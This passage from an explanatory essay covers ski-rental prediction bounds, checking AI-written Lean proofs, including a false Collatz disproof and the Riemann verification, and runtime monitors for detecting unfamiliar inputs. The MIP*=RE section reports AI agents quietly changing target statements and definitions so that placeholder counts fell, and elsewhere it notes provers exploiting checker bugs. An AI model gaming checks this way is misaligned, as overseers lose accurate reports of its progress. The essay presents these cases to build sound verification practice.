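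Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina proposed a compromise in 2018, which Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, analyse. It has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust in the prediction. If the forecast is at least 100 days, the skier buys on day 100λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, those are days 50 and 200, and there are four cases:

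- The forecast is long and the season is long. The skier pays 49 + 100 = 149, or 1.49 times the optimum.
- The forecast is long but the season is short. The worst case is a season that ends on day 50, when the skier has paid 149 instead of 50, or 2.98 times the optimum.
- The forecast is short and the season is short. The skier only rents, which is optimal.
- The forecast is short but the season is long. The skier pays at most 199 + 100 = 299 instead of 100, or 2.99 times the optimum.

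The cost is therefore at most 1.5 times the optimum if the forecast is right and at most 3 times if it is wrong. In general the limits are 1 + λ, called the *consistency*, and 1 + 1/λ, called the *robustness*. A second version of the rule picks the buying day at random. This lowers most of the limits, but the limits then apply only to the average cost over the random choices.

| λ | Fixed day, forecast right | Fixed day, forecast wrong | Random day, forecast right | Random day, forecast wrong |
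|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forecast ignored) | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.27 | 2.58 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.13 | 4.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.05 | 11.6 |

No rule with a fixed buying day can avoid this trade-off. Suppose the forecast is 200 days and the skier wants to pay at most 150 if it is right. The skier must then buy by day 51. If the skier buys on day 51 and the season ends that day, the skier has paid 150 when renting would have cost 51, which is 2.94 times as much. Buying earlier makes the worst-case ratio higher. Wei and Zhang show that the lowest achievable worst-case ratio approaches 1 + 1/λ as the purchase price rises, and they prove a similar limit for rules that pick the buying day at random.

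Small forecast errors usually do less damage than the worst case suggests. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) gives a second limit for the fixed-day rule, 1 + λ + error/((1 − λ) × optimum), where the error is how many days off the forecast was. With λ = 0.5, a forecast of 110 days and a season of 90, the limit is 1.94 instead of 3.

A record of past forecasts can help choose λ. If forecasts fall on the correct side of 100 days with probability *q*, the average ratio is at most 1 + *q*λ + (1 − *q*)/λ. This bound is lowest at λ = √((1 − *q*)/*q*). For *q* = 80%, this gives λ = 0.5 and an average of at most 1.8, slightly better than ignoring the forecast. If conditions change and the forecasts become useless, the bound of 1.8 no longer holds, but the limit of 3 still does.

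Some newer methods use a forecast that gives a probability for each possible season length. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) reports that its method costs less than the 2018 method when the forecast is correct, with the same worst-case limit. But *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves that any rule that loses very little when such a forecast is right must risk a much larger loss when the forecast is badly wrong.

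### Loose bounds, expensive bounds and wrong numbers

A valid bound can be too loose to be useful. For independent sets, the simplest relaxation allows fractions of nodes, as long as any two linked nodes add up to at most 1. Taking half of every node always satisfies this, so the bound is at least half the number of nodes. For Chen and Li's 500-node networks, it is at least 250, although the largest sets have about 19 nodes. Even for a perfect answer, the bound would guarantee less than 8% of the best possible size. A tighter relaxation might require every group of mutually linked nodes to add up to at most 1, but there can be an enormous number of such groups.

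Good bounds can also take too much computation to find. Chen and Li have no certified optimum for networks of 1,000 nodes or more, so nobody can tell from their results how far either method's answers are from the best possible ones on networks of that size. A user without a certified optimum can still report the best bound found so far along with the answer, as Eurasia Review recommends.

A bound applies only to the objective as written, so it can't show whether that objective was the wrong one, as when health spending is used in place of health need. It also depends on the numbers in the problem being correct. If the value of each item in the bag could be 10% too high or too low, the packing listed at 50 might be worth only 45, while the bound could rise to 59.4. The packing's certificate then falls from 92.6% to about 76%, and further searching by the solver can't raise it.

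## Checking proofs written by AI

Anyone can check the bound on the bag of items with a few lines of arithmetic, no matter who found it. A mathematical proof is also easier to check than to find, but a long one can be too much for human readers. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and were 99% sure it was right, as Xataka recounts in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to have a computer check every step. AI systems now write much longer proofs, and mathematicians accept them because a computer has checked every step.

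### Finding a proof and checking it

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing statements and proofs in a formal language and checking each step. Most of the recent AI results use Lean, along with Mathlib, its library of standard definitions and theorems. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number", and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is a mechanical task much like checking that 7 is a whole number.

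*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) starts with the simple theorem that if ρ is a real number below 1, then 0 < 1 − ρ. A user can type one command that searches for a proof from the known inequalities, or use a library lemma to rewrite 0 < 1 − ρ as ρ < 1 and point out that this is the assumption. In both cases, a large part of Lean translates the commands into a detailed proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every inference in it. The search can use guesswork or an AI model because the kernel should reject any wrong step.

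This strictness also reveals small errors in published work. When Mejari and colleagues formalised a lemma from a standard engineering textbook, they found that it holds with probability one rather than for every possible sequence of noise, as its wording may suggest.

The kernel certifies that a particular proof establishes a particular formal statement from particular axioms, which are assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. It doesn't check whether the statement means what people intended or whether the axioms are acceptable. Lean has three standard axioms, but a user can add others, including the claim itself, which can then be proved in one line. A placeholder called "sorry" closes any gap in a proof, but Lean warns about it and includes it when a reader asks for the list of axioms used. The kernel is also a program that may have bugs, so it belongs to the trusted base.

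The native_decide command enlarges the trusted base by relying on Lean's compiler, which is far bigger than the kernel and has had bugs that allowed false proofs. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 proofs released by the developers of two AI provers. None had a placeholder, but 11 of the 197 from one prover used native_decide. A third prover's "released proofs" for the same test were the problem statements with placeholders instead of proofs.

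### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and the kernel accepted it.

The disproof was wrong. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can't be true. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts such a proof can also be made to accept the Collatz conjecture, and its acceptance of Kumar's file was no evidence either way. The kernel accepted the proof because it lacked a check on one kind of definition. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, calls this an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's logic, in an account that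 skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it that day in Lean 4.32.2, which adds the missing check.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted authors. It confirms that the proved statement is the requested one and allows only approved axioms. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, acknowledges in its release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), that comparator didn't help here. Comparator still relied on the official kernel to check the proof, and the kernel had the bug.

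The disproof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, a second kernel that should have caught the error. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in a different programming language, and it included the check that the official kernel lacked, but the outdated version lacked a different check. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had carried over that part of the design.

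Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Either way, multiplying small probabilities can be misleading. If two checkers each miss one honest mistake in a thousand, and they miss them independently, both will miss only one in a million. But a system that keeps searching until both checkers accept something is in effect searching for that one. It puts optimisation pressure on the checkers, much as a model that games unit tests puts pressure on the tests.

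Six days before the Collatz bug was fixed, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) fixed several more, including another that comparator alone would have missed. In September, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more soundness problems, found through adversarial testing with AI.

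Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows Lean's blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof, the result of a fault in a function that cuts pieces out of text. Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes. The repairs probably leave Lean more reliable than it was in June, but they also mean that a reader learns little from "checked in Lean" without the version number.

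### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of ½. If true, the conjecture limits how far the prime numbers can deviate from their average distribution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Alpöge estimates that the argument would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language, and nobody has read all of it.

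A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. In a joint statement, which Mint (2026) quotes at length, they expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of separate checks, which HeadTopics summarises in *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

The first check was to rebuild everything from the source files. All 175,187 compiled without errors. Dozens of people did the same on their own computers and got an identical file of 61,570,595,788 bytes, according to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*. Sutherland's log also includes a rebuild on a machine without a network connection, which matched byte for byte, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. These matches make it very unlikely that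 the result came from a doctored copy of Lean or from code other than what Alpöge published.

That large file is an *inert export*. Lean source files can run programs while Lean processes them, and a malicious program could interfere with the checking. The bug Hulin found needed such a program. An export contains the definitions, statements and detailed proofs but nothing that runs, so the checkers could work on it without being exposed to the source code. An export would not have stopped the Collatz disproof, which relied on a bug in what the kernel accepted as a proof.

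The table compares how the checkers dealt with the two proofs.

| Checker | False Collatz disproof, July | Riemann proof, November |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Accepted it because of a bug | Accepted every file |
| nanoda | A week-old version accepted it because of another bug | Accepted the export in 27 min 42 s |
| lean4lean | Had the same bug as the official kernel | Accepted every file, five of them after a rerun with a higher limit on computation |
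| con-leche | No reported result | Accepted the export in 3 min 15 s |

On 22 November the official kernel was still working through the complete export, although it had already accepted each file separately.

The joint statement also lists a checker called con-ron. Con-leche and con-ron both come with soundness proofs, which are formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. This is the best protection so far against what went wrong in July, because a programmer who forgets a check should be unable to complete the soundness proof. But a soundness proof needs its own checker and specification, and con-leche still depends on the compiler and hardware that run it, so it helps that nanoda, which has a different author and design, gives the same result.

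thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a note in which Alpöge wrote that the formal version made no assumptions. The list of axioms confirms this. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nothing in the 17 million lines assumes the hypothesis or any other unproved claim.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge didn't write, still has to be checked. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement for Mathlib, along with a proof of a classic theorem about primes. A serious mistake in the underlying definitions would probably have surfaced during that proof. Two separate comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Sutherland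 also tested whether other statements known to be equivalent could be derived from the result.

The same library also contains a proof of a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Headlines about "the generalised Riemann hypothesis" can suggest a broader result, and a reader can find out exactly what was proved only by reading the formal statement.

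Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at about zero, and it is hard to see what further evidence of correctness a sceptic could ask for. The mathematician Daniel Litt noted that no human understands the proof yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

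### Correct proofs of faulty statements

Few formal statements are as well studied as that of the Riemann hypothesis. Developers usually test AI provers on collections of exercises translated into Lean, and Lean's kernel can't detect a mistake in the translation. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used collections, about 10,000 problems in all.

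The checks produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of them, the computer could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other. Many of the rest are warnings about possible trouble. In Lean, every division and subtraction has an answer, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. This total isn't an error rate, because some warnings are false alarms and the same exercise can appear in several versions of a collection.

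One exercise concerned a repeating sequence and the smallest number of places, N, by which it can be shifted and still look the same. An early formal version required that no number below N had this property. But 0 is below N, and shifting a sequence by 0 places always leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the requirement, so any conclusion followed from assuming it. An AI prover could get full marks by pointing out the contradiction, without doing the intended mathematics. The fix is to require that no *positive* number below N has the property.

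Other mistakes make a true exercise impossible to prove, so faulty statements can lower a prover's score as well as raise it. Yang and colleagues compared texts automatically and estimated that 15.2% of the formal statements in one test set don't match the original problems, which is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert judgement.

Even auditors can misjudge a statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count the formal version of a linear algebra exercise as faulty because it omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they describe as necessary. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the formal version is true and more general than the exercise.

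### Statements that drift during a long project

Errors can also enter the statements during a large project. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalise a theorem from quantum computing. MIP\* = RE describes what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. Its discoverers had already had to repair their proof because of a gap in an earlier argument. The agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days.

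By 29 April only one placeholder remained, in the main theorem, but 114 of the 283 target statements and definitions were not fully formalised. When a proof was hard, agents had sometimes changed what they were proving. One lemma assumed the existence of the object it was supposed to construct. Elsewhere, an agent had defined a quantity as the expression it was supposed to equal, which made the equation true by definition. The altered statements and definitions all compiled. The number of placeholders was a proxy for progress, and the agents had lowered it partly by moving the difficulty elsewhere. Restoring the intended statements raised the number from one to ten before the team closed the last gap on 23 May.

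The finished library rests on five checks:

1. Every file compiles, and none contains a placeholder.
2. An audit in the kernel confirms that the proof uses only the standard axioms.
3. Automatic scanners look for suspicious assumptions, such as one that repeats the theorem's conclusion.
4. Review agents compare each change with the published paper and with a blueprint that links every claim to its formal counterpart.
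5. An author of the original paper compares the main statements with the published ones, and the team reviews the definitions they depend on, down to Lean's most basic terms.

A program can carry out the first three, but the last two depend on judgement. More than half of the project's 21,651 review comments were about the mathematics and whether it agreed with the paper. The work also corrected the paper by adding two conditions that its theorem needed and fixing some incorrect error bounds.

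### A procedure for accepting a proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions for any proof "verified in Lean", which Xataka lists. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Combined with the lessons of July and of the long formalisation, they lead to a procedure that a careful reader could follow:

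1. Fix the statement before the search for a proof begins, and preferably use one that other people wrote. Read every definition it depends on. Try it on small cases, including zero, and see whether its assumptions contradict each other.
2. Rebuild the proof from source on an isolated machine, and record the versions of Lean and its libraries.
3. Make an inert export and use a comparison tool to confirm that the theorem in it is the one from step 1.
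4. List the axioms, and reject any placeholder, unexplained axiom or reliance on the compiler.
5. Run up-to-date versions of at least two separately written kernels on the export, if possible including one with a soundness proof. Keep the export, and run the kernels again when their developers fix a soundness bug.

Repeating step 5 takes little time. Even for the Riemann proof, the slower of the two timed runs on the export took less than half an hour, though on a machine running 80 threads at once. A reader following the procedure would have rejected the Collatz disproof at this step if they had updated nanoda.

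Not every proof needs every check. A mathematician who formalises a lemma to catch honest mistakes can rely on the official kernel, since nobody is trying to get a false proof past it. A proof from an AI system needs more scrutiny if training rewarded the system for getting proofs accepted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three supposed successes of one such prover depended on a bug in an old version of Lean. The bug made Lean report a proof as finished although the kernel had never checked it in the normal way.

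### How much carries over to software

Lean is also a programming language, and the same kernel can check proofs about programs. In early 2026 an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new version correct. In the lecture *Lean*, de Moura (2026) stressed that the program was proved correct rather than tested, and that the proof covers every possible input. One of the main theorems, which kirancodes reproduces in *log who watches the watchers*, is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original.

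That post then describes a search for bugs in the verified library, lean-zip, which found two. According to its conclusion, quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, the proofs covered neither bug. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker makes a program unusable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. The commenter objected that the post's title made the proofs seem unreliable, though the search had found no error in the proved code. That is fair, but whether a bug was in the proved code matters little to a company whose server crashes.

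Steps 2 to 5 apply to software almost unchanged, but the trusted base also includes the compiler, the runtime and the hardware, because a program, unlike a theorem, still has to run after the kernel accepts the proof. The proof about lean-zip does not rule out the memory error, just as a proof about a neural network in exact arithmetic does not rule out rounding errors.

Step 1 carries over much less well. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and mathematicians have studied it for more than 160 years. The round-trip property also fits on one line, but a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. The property doesn't cover the size of the compressed file, the running time, or what happens when someone tries to decompress a damaged file. Each of these needs its own theorem, and Lean doesn't warn a developer who forgets one.

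For a component with a short and nearly complete specification, such as a sorting routine, the procedure should give almost as much assurance as it does in mathematics. For a system such as a hospital's booking software, most of the risk is in requirements that nobody has written down. A buyer of "verified" software should therefore ask for a plain-language list of the theorems, then have someone who didn't write it spend a few days looking for failures that the theorems don't rule out.

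## Detecting single inputs outside the certified regime

A trade scale needs only a simple monitor because its certified regime is defined by a single number, the load. A camera image consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody knows how to write down the limits they must stay within.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three kinds. A *condition monitor* checks whether the system is operating under the conditions its designers specified. An *input monitor* compares the input with the training data before the model processes it. A *model monitor* examines the model's internal activity or its output for signs of a wrong answer.

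Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the corresponding problems with a car built to read traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating conditions, which a condition monitor could detect from the car's location. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data may contain too few examples of it, so an input monitor is the appropriate check. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data do contain, and then only a model monitor has much chance of detecting the problem.

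### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues built all three for a system that finds the runway in a camera image so that an aircraft can calculate its position. The model is a small, fast object detector, which they trained on 6,410 synthetic images.

The condition monitor is a set of range checks on position and attitude, which an aircraft could get from sensors such as GPS. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to either side. Roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees, and the nose must be between level and 8 degrees down. Such checks are easy to verify, but they depend on the sensors being right and on engineers having listed every condition that matters. The written specification also requires clear daylight, which the monitor doesn't check because the dataset has no record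 of the weather.

The input monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It fits a curve to the distribution of each property in the training images and rejects a new image if any property falls in the extreme tails. This assumes that foreign images differ from the training images in at least one of the four properties, but a picture of a motorway could easily be similar in all four and pass.

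The model monitor uses the numbers that the detector computes just before its output. The researchers collected these numbers for correct detections in the training images, divided them into groups and drew the smallest possible box around each group. A new detection raises an alarm if its numbers lie outside every box.

They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The model got 20.2% of the images wrong by a strict standard, which counted a prediction as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true outlines was at least 70% of the area covered by either outline. The table is calculated from the published results.

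| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Condition | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Input | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Model | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the share of errors it caught would match the share of images it rejected. The condition and input monitors did only slightly better than this, and the difference could be chance. The model monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. The gains from the three monitors nearly add up. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but monitors that rejected images independently at random would show much the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the monitors still discard too many good answers for safety-critical use.

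The condition monitor did poorly at catching errors because the model was almost as accurate outside the specified conditions as within them. The model was right on 78% of the images the monitor rejected and 80% of those it accepted.

The input monitor was more useful on corrupted images. With the strongest brightening, the model got 60.5% wrong and the monitor rejected every image. With light noise, the monitor caught all the errors but rejected 99.8% of the images, although the model was right on 68% of them. A medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the error rate to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected only 19.4% of those images, about the same share as for uncorrupted images.

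The model monitor caught only 6% of the errors under heavy noise. One likely reason is that it examines the runways the model has detected, so it has nothing to examine when the model misses the runway.

### Distance, confidence and disagreement

Researchers usually describe the following methods as detecting *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs that don't come from the same source as the training data. Under Dario and colleagues' classification, these methods are model monitors because they all rely on what the model computes.

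*Feature distance* uses the numbers in a late layer of the network, called features, as a summary of the input. In the common Mahalanobis version, it works like this:

1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. For each class, compute the average features and how much they vary.
3. Find the distance from a new input's features to the nearest class average, counting a deviation for more if that feature normally varies little.
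4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, for example one that 95% of familiar test inputs stay below.

Another version measures the distance to the nearest training examples. Both rely on foreign inputs having unusual features, but nothing in training makes a network learn features that its task doesn't need. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

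*Confidence scores* use a classifier's output, which starts as a raw score *z* for each class. The *softmax* function converts these scores into probabilities by dividing each eᶻ by the sum of eᶻ over all classes. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. Another raises an alarm when the *energy* score, log Σeᶻ, is low. Raw scores of 10, 4 and 3 give the top class a probability of 99.7%, and so do scores of 4, −2 and −3, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The energy scores are about 10 and 4, so the energy monitor can distinguish the two cases. It relies on familiar inputs producing higher raw scores.

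Both scores miss foreign inputs that strongly resemble a known class in the features the network uses. They also raise false alarms on familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as a photograph of objects from two classes. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores barely distinguished such photographs from foreign ones, with an AUC of about 0.6.

*Ensemble disagreement* requires several networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Suppose one network gives two classes 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. The average is 50% each, the same as if both networks had been undecided. A standard measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0.53 bits for the contradicting pair and zero for the undecided pair.

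The method assumes that networks that give similar outputs on familiar inputs will give different outputs on foreign ones, so it misses any foreign input on which they all give the same wrong output. More training data can make this worse, because a narrower range of models fits the data and their outputs differ less, even on foreign inputs. Li and colleagues found that a related method, which represents uncertainty about a network's last layer, became worse at detecting foreign inputs as they added familiar examples.

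### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

A classifier learns a boundary between its classes, and its confidence measures how far an input is from that boundary. For example, a classifier might separate cats from dogs by a single measurement *x* and give "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2*x*)). If most training animals have values between −1 and 1, its confidence near the edges of that range is about 88%. It would give an aeroplane with *x* = 10 a 99.9999998% probability of being a dog.

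Larger networks can behave the same way. A network built from ReLU neurons computes a piecewise linear function, so as an input moves away from the training data, in most directions the scores eventually follow a straight line and the gap between the classes keeps growing. The network can then make high-confidence predictions on inputs that a good calibration result doesn't cover. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) cites a 2019 paper by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf on such predictions far from the training data.

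### When foreign images seemed more likely than familiar ones

Classifiers don't learn how common an input is, so researchers hoped to do better with generative models, which learn a probability distribution over whole inputs. A monitor could then reject any input with a low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model needed 3.46 bits per colour value to encode new photographs of the same kind, but only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the monitor would tend to reject the animals and vehicles before the house numbers. Images of a single colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.59 bits, and averaging five models made no difference.

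The researchers' first explanation was that the house-number images have roughly the same average colour values as the photographs but vary less, so their values lie in the middle of the photographs' range. Making images greyer also raised their likelihood.

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a more general explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But a real series has around 600 heads, because far more sequences have about that many. An input's likelihood can therefore be suspiciously high. Their test checks whether the likelihood is typical, and it detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases.

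*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) added that a model can assign a very high density to a region so thin that it contains almost no probability. This would explain why the models never generate the foreign images to which they assign high density. *Resultant* (2024) still described the fundamental reasons for the paradox as unresolved.

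The problem also occurs outside photography. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that a model of brain recordings gave higher likelihoods to artificially smoothed signals than to normal ones. The model also gave high likelihoods to recordings with completely flat channels, which a disconnected electrode might well produce.

### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

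Benchmarks for these detectors often measure the share of foreign inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with several confidence scores and found that, on average, they accepted more than 60% of foreign images.

Detection results depend heavily on how much the foreign inputs differ from the training data. *Catalyst* (2026) combined its method with an older one and reports 33% fewer missed foreign images on a benchmark where they differed greatly from the training data, but only a marginal improvement where they were similar to it. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained on both images and text, and reports an AUC of 0.84 on a difficult set of similar images, but 61% of the foreign images still went undetected.

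How well a detector works also depends on the model. Krumpl and colleagues tried 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently on the same images. Detection tended to improve as the network's accuracy rose to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and became slightly worse on average above that. The pairing of detector and network accounted for 21% of the variation in results, more than either did separately. Several leading detectors did best on the standard network, for which their developers had probably tuned them. A team that retrains its model should therefore test the detector again, even if the model has become more accurate.

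### Why no detector works against everything

Better methods can improve these figures, but what they can guarantee is limited. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues showed that, without restrictions on the foreign inputs, no training method always approaches the best possible detector as it receives more familiar examples.

One obstacle is that the same input can arise inside or outside the regime. For example, a blurred image might come from ordinary haze, which the regime includes, or from a damaged lens, which it doesn't. The best response depends on how common damaged lenses are, and a training set of familiar images contains no information about that.

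Detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. Roughly, any finite set of examples leaves out some rare familiar inputs, and the examples would look the same if those inputs were foreign, so the method has to accept or reject them without evidence. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it helps little in practice.

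*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to detectors judged by AUC. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the requirement for learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the situation, which makes detection learnable in several more cases but not all.

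Detection becomes possible under suitable restrictions, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Developers can also supply examples of unfamiliar inputs, but these mainly help detect similar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice. A developer who says that a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs should therefore be able to say which kinds.

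### Why most alarms are false when foreign inputs are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if there is little to detect. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside the regime, and a monitor detects 95% of those but also raises an alarm on 5% of the inputs inside it. Out of 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are outside, and the monitor detects 95 of them.
- 99,900 are inside, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 4,995 of them.

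Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct. In a benchmark where half of the inputs are foreign, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. The AUC and the share of foreign inputs that the monitor misses would be the same in both cases, because neither depends on how common foreign inputs are.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. Applying a second monitor with the same error rates to only the alarms would raise the share of real ones to 27%, but only if the two monitors' errors were independent, which is doubtful if both use the same network's features.

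The monitor is more informative when it raises no alarm. Only 5 of the 94,910 inputs without an alarm are outside the regime, or about 1 in 19,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 among all inputs. Whether this reduction justifies 4,995 false alarms depends on what the system does after each one. A person who must investigate every alarm will soon learn that nearly all of them are false.

### Judging a monitor on errors

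The calculation counts a flagged input as a success for the monitor if it lies outside the regime and as a false alarm if it lies inside, whether or not the model would get it right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting unusual inputs is only a proxy for detecting wrong answers. "Unusual" also has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, but no particular step clearly made the images unusual. It is usually much clearer whether each answer was right.

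The best monitor can differ between the two goals. This table shows average AUCs for three methods in tests by Krumpl and colleagues. GRAM compares activity patterns across many layers of the network with those from training.

| Method | Wrong answers vs right ones, familiar images | Foreign images vs familiar ones the network got right | Foreign images vs familiar ones the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
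| Highest softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM distinguishes foreign images from familiar ones well, whether or not the network classifies the familiar ones correctly. But it does no better than chance at finding errors on familiar images. The softmax probability finds many of those errors, and for the same reason it tends to confuse the misclassified images with foreign ones. If most of a system's errors are on familiar images, it would be a mistake to choose GRAM because it separates foreign images better.

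A detector can also miss many foreign inputs without much harm if the model still handles them correctly. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and more than 95% of the sentence pairs from a different dataset got past every confidence score. That dataset poses the same kind of question, so the model may have judged many of the pairs correctly.

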